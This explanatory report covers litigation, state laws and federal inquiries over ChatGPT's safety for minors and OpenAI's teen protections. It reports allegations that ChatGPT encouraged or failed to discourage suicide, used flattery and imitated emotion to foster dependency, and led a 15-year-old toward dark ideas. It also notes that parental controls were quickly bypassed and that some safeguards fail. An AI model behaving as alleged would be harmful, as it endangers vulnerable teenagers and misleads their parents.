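| What the Raines wanted a court to require | What OpenAI was doing by late November 2026 | Result |
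|---|---|---|
| Age verification for users | Predicting age, and asking for proof mainly to correct mistakes | Not met |
| Parental consent and parental controls for every minor | Offering controls on linked accounts, without checking consent in the United States | Met in part |
| An automatic end to conversations about self-harm or suicide methods | Giving crisis lines and continuing to talk | Not met |
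| Reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts | Alerting linked parents if staff find acute distress | Met in part |
| Refusals on suicide methods that users cannot get around | Training models to refuse, though some safeguards still fail | Met in part |
| Prominent warnings about psychological dependency | Reminding teenagers to take breaks and that ChatGPT is an AI | Met in part |
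| No marketing to minors without safety disclosures | Admitting that safeguards can fail, while promoting ChatGPT to families as safe | Disputed |
| Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | Publishing its own tests and consulting outside advisers | Not met |

The Raines also wanted OpenAI to delete any models and training data built from minors' conversations obtained without proper safeguards. Parents can now opt a linked account out of training, but that does not affect models OpenAI has already built.

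### The remedies OpenAI adopted and the ones it did not

OpenAI's reason for not requiring **age verification** from every user is adults' privacy. That concern is serious, because the Raines' request would have made hundreds of millions of adults prove their age. But it doesn't explain why a user who repeatedly says she is 13 can keep an adult account without OpenAI asking for proof.

OpenAI came closer to meeting the demand for **parental controls**, but the Raines were not satisfied. They amended their complaint in October 2025 (MLex, *OpenAI, Altman face amended California complaint over suicide*, 2025), calling the new measures "cosmetic changes" and objecting that parents had to find, understand and turn on the controls themselves. They also cited a Washington Post reporter who had bypassed the controls within minutes.

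They wrongly said the controls did not alert parents when a child discussed self-harm. OpenAI had begun sending such alerts to linked parents three weeks earlier. Their broader complaint still holds. They wanted OpenAI to verify a parent's consent before letting minors in, but a teenager in the United States can still open an account alone and refuse to link it to a parent's. OpenAI says that letting teenagers decide whether to link accounts, and not showing parents their chats, protects teenagers' privacy.

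OpenAI has not adopted the Raines' proposal for **ending conversations about self-harm**. Instead, ChatGPT is meant to respond with sympathy, give a crisis line and keep talking. The Raines contrast this with copyright, where they say OpenAI was willing to cut users off. By November 2026, ChatGPT could also end a typed conversation over a serious concern about harm to other people, which is a closer comparison. OpenAI therefore has the means to do the same for self-harm and has chosen not to.

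That choice is easier to defend than the others. A 15-year-old who has just told someone for the first time that she wants to die may feel punished if the chat closes. The Raines cite the open letter that suicide-prevention experts sent OpenAI in September 2025, but those experts asked for something milder. They wanted ChatGPT to tell a suicidal user at once, "I am not a human and cannot provide the support you need", and to direct the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. ChatGPT could do that without closing the chat. It could also end a conversation only when the user keeps asking about methods, which is nearer to what the Raines requested.

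OpenAI has not announced anything like the **quarterly audits**. An auditor could check how quickly alerts reach parents, or how often age prediction misses a teenager, without publishing anyone's chats, so privacy can't be the obstacle. Outsiders have had to test both by setting up accounts for fictional children. Of the four remedies, audits would do the most to settle arguments about the other three.

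### Where the Raine case stands

The Raines' case has moved slowly. Fortune (2025) reported that on 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey. Four of these seven people had died by suicide. The plaintiffs then asked the courts to handle their cases and the Raines' together.

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026. His order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), put the 12 cases it covered on hold until a trial judge could take over. OpenAI had supported the request, but Matthew Raine had opposed it, perhaps because his family had sued first and stood to lose time.

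Only two of the eight cases in the original request involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The other six involved adults, whom a teen version of ChatGPT would not protect.

By 1 December 2026 the proceeding had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The central legal dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. Under strict product liability, a family can win by proving that a defective product caused the harm, even if its maker was careful. If the court agrees with OpenAI, the families will have to rely on claims such as negligence, which require proof that OpenAI was careless.

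The answer may also affect whether a jury hears about the protections OpenAI added later. California generally bars plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, so that companies have no reason to put off repairs. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. The Raines argue that safer designs were available before Adam died. Telling a jury that OpenAI launched parental controls five weeks after they sued would help their case.

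### California's law and the ballot proposal

California's legislature acted before any court did. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It regulates "companion chatbots", and gives companies three duties towards any user they know to be a minor:

- Tell the user that they are talking to an AI.
- During continuing use, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
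- Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

For users of any age, a company must also have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal messages, including referrals to crisis services. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law probably covers ChatGPT, although OpenAI doesn't market it as a companion. The definition includes systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. ChatGPT has a memory and an adjustable level of warmth, and some teenagers confide in it every night. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical support, but a general chatbot is unlikely to qualify. OpenAI could still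 argue that the legislature meant the law for apps like Character.AI.

If the law does apply, OpenAI's teen version seems to go beyond it in some ways. ChatGPT can suggest a break sooner than the law requires, and its rules forbid romantic roleplay as well as explicit material. But the law doesn't require age verification, parental controls, alerts to parents or independent audits, so it gave the Raines little of what they had asked for. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The public will be able to see those figures, but they won't include crises that a chatbot missed.

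The duties towards minors also depend on what a company knows. OpenAI clearly knows that a user is a minor if she enters her real age. It is less clear whether it "knows" when its software only estimates that she is a minor, or when she says she is 13 while using an adult account. A law written this way gives companies some reason to avoid finding out users' ages, though OpenAI has chosen to estimate them.

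Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure with stricter rules. OpenAI filed a rival measure, and in January 2026 the two merged their proposals. The joint version would have required companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls and undergo independent child-safety audits. The sponsors appear to have set the ballot campaign aside later that winter and turned to the legislature. OpenAI had supported making audits compulsory for the whole industry, but it could have commissioned one for ChatGPT without waiting for a law.

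### Florida's complaint

On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court in Highlands County. The complaint opens by quoting OpenAI's parental-controls page, to which the state replies, "Not so."

The Raines have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to their son's death. Florida is relying mainly on its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, so much of its case depends on whether OpenAI misled the public, including parents, about safety. The state also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance and wants to hold Altman personally liable.

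Florida alleges that ChatGPT makes minors dependent on it, gives them dangerous advice and collects their data without parental oversight. The state says tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use the chatbot. It makes no claim under federal law, but it cites the federal children's privacy rule as a standard that OpenAI should have met. That rule requires a company to get a parent's consent before knowingly collecting personal information from a child under 13.

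Some of Florida's claims are out of date or overstated. The state alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever", but OpenAI had been rolling out age prediction since January and could ask users to prove their age. Florida also says that ChatGPT lacks basic controls for notifying parents, then acknowledges in the same paragraph that parents with linked accounts can get alerts in "limited situations". Its better point is that OpenAI doesn't require minors to link their accounts to a parent's, so many parents will never get these alerts.

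The scientific evidence is mixed too. Florida cites a Drexel University study of Reddit posts in which teenagers described signs of addiction to companion chatbots, and extends the finding to ChatGPT. Florida also cites tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which did use ChatGPT but predate most of the new protections.

Florida sued 11 weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, so its complaint does not cover the product. The launch addresses some of the criticisms, but it may also have increased OpenAI's legal risk. A state suing over deceptive safety claims could contrast the Youth AI Safety Institute's test results with OpenAI's stated aim of making a teen version that is safe even without parental controls.

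### The eight state suits and the federal inquiry

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they coordinated the suits, shared lawyers and used long identical passages. The eight suits therefore don't reflect eight independent investigations.

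The suits mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. To varying degrees, they emphasise what the company told parents and the dangers to children, including conversations that encouraged suicide or failed to discourage it. They allege that even the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ contributed to a false impression of safety. They also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitating human emotion to build dependency, and of collecting children's data without proper consent or adequate steps to identify which users were children. Montana's suit includes a claim under state privacy law.

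ChatGPT for Teens had been available for eight weeks by then. The charges that Bernard and Hendrix describe don't depend on it, because they concern OpenAI's conduct and claims over a longer period. A better product in August 2026 wouldn't change whether OpenAI's earlier statements to parents were true. But ChatGPT for Teens could matter a great deal if a state wins and a judge has to decide what OpenAI must still change.

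These arguments resemble those that states made against Meta over social media, in a dispute that ended in a settlement in August 2026. In mid-October, similar claims against OpenAI were pending in courts in nine states, including Florida. The eight newest suits were days old, so OpenAI had not yet had to answer them in court.

The Federal Trade Commission asked seven companies about chatbots and children in September 2025 and opened a broader inquiry in the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The requests could cover ChatGPT for Teens, but as reported they don't single out minors or the teen version.

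### The private suits of October 2026

On 13 October, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action, *Doe v. OpenAI*, in federal court in California. Their case concerns how OpenAI acquired children's data, so they don't have to show that a conversation harmed anyone. The next day, four people or families sued in San Francisco over harm they attribute to ChatGPT.

One of the four is Charbel Habib, a civil engineer from Lebanon whose son Mathias died by suicide in April 2026, aged 15. According to The San Francisco Focal, Mathias started using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. He was 13 at most. Habib alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas about existence that Mathias hadn't asked about. Habib says that when Mathias began writing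 about suicide in late March, ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services.

Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. No court has tested the grieving family's allegations. Conversations with a chatbot can also be a sign of distress that began elsewhere, which a police investigation might miss.

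If the allegations are accurate, this case is a harder test of OpenAI's protections than the Raines', because Mathias died after OpenAI had introduced parental controls, the Under-18 Principles and age prediction, whereas Adam died before parental controls existed. A court would need to know what age Mathias had given, whether OpenAI was treating his account as a teenager's, and whether age prediction was available in his country yet. If OpenAI knew he was 15, the case would suggest that its rules for minors failed in the kind of conversation they were meant for. If OpenAI took him for an adult, the case would suggest that it failed to work out his age. He died four months before ChatGPT for Teens launched.

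Tech Justice Law also filed suits for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say months of conversations with ChatGPT led to psychosis. The group does not describe either as a minor. It expected its new cases to join the coordinated proceeding, and Habib's case was part of it by 1 December. If OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service succeeds, it would weaken the product liability claims in that proceeding.

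### Did pressure produce the measures?

The families' lawyers and OpenAI give different reasons for the controls. Raine and Raine say the company introduced them hastily "in response to public backlash", while OpenAI presents them as part of continuing work.

The dates partly support both accounts. OpenAI launched Study Mode four weeks before the Raines sued, and ChatGPT already suggested breaks, so the lawsuit can't have caused either. Outsiders can't check how far the company's earlier work on family features had progressed. But OpenAI clearly moved faster after the lawsuit, taking parental controls from a vague promise to a working product in five weeks.

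OpenAI says it consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware on the controls, but it did not say what they had asked for. Both were still reviewing its restructuring, which it completed in October 2025, so the company had strong reason to listen to them and to show publicly that it was doing so.

The evidence that outside pressure led to OpenAI's changes is weaker for some later measures. Senate Bill 243 may have influenced when OpenAI published its Under-18 Principles, which came out two weeks before the law took effect, but most of the principles go further than the law. Age prediction also had a commercial purpose, since the company wanted to offer erotic content to adults. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens 11 weeks after Florida sued, but it had been building the main parts for a year. The eight states sued after the launch, so their suits can't have caused it, although OpenAI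 may have expected more lawsuits.

Pressure probably made OpenAI act sooner and on more subjects, but the company decided how far to go. It mostly chose measures that kept teenagers on ChatGPT and left it in charge of checking its own work. It did not accept an independent monitor or require parental consent, as it probably would have done if it had simply given in to its critics.

OpenAI's commitment also seemed to waver when it thought a problem was under control. On 14 October 2025, Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax restrictions in most cases. He said ChatGPT should be able to "act like a friend" for users who wanted that, though ten months later OpenAI's rules for teenagers stopped it from calling itself their friend. The Raines cite Altman's post as evidence that the company still put engagement ahead of safety.

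### Should minors have access at all?

Charbel Habib has argued more forcefully than any lawmaker for keeping children off chatbots. He accepts that AI will help cure cancer and make people more productive. But "none of that happens in a chat with a fifteen-year-old," he said, and he asked why OpenAI should engage with children at all.

His argument is strong because it doesn't depend on a particular safeguard failing. The most serious alleged harms develop over weeks of private conversation, and no single message has to look dangerous. Mathias's family says he had no history that would have marked him as vulnerable, so a system that monitored only teenagers with known problems would have missed him. Parents can't supervise conversations they can't see, and alerts depend on an account link that the teenager can refuse. It seems reasonable to expect a company to wait until it can show that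 its product is safe for children, as a drug manufacturer would have to.

Those who want access with safeguards, including OpenAI, reply that a ban would leave many teenagers using less safe chatbots or the adult version of ChatGPT. To keep teenagers off the adult version, a ban would have to make every adult prove their age. Some teenagers would also lose help, including students who have no one at home to explain algebra and girls who can't safely ask their parents about abuse.

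In October 2025, on the day California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared that its broad restrictions could amount to a total ban on minors using such products. Supporters could fairly answer that the products aren't ready for children if no company can meet the bill's standard.

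Common Sense Media takes a position between the two, advising that nobody under 18 use ChatGPT or other AI for companionship, which still allows homework help. OpenAI could follow that advice by building a version that helps with schoolwork, quickly passes personal troubles to a human, and has no long-term memory or adjustable warmth. This would keep most of the educational benefit and remove much of what the families blame for dependency.

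But teenagers don't always keep homework and personal troubles separate. Adam Raine started with geometry and chemistry. Mathias Habib, according to his father, mentioned a book about a Stoic philosopher, a subject a good teacher would want a 15-year-old to discuss.
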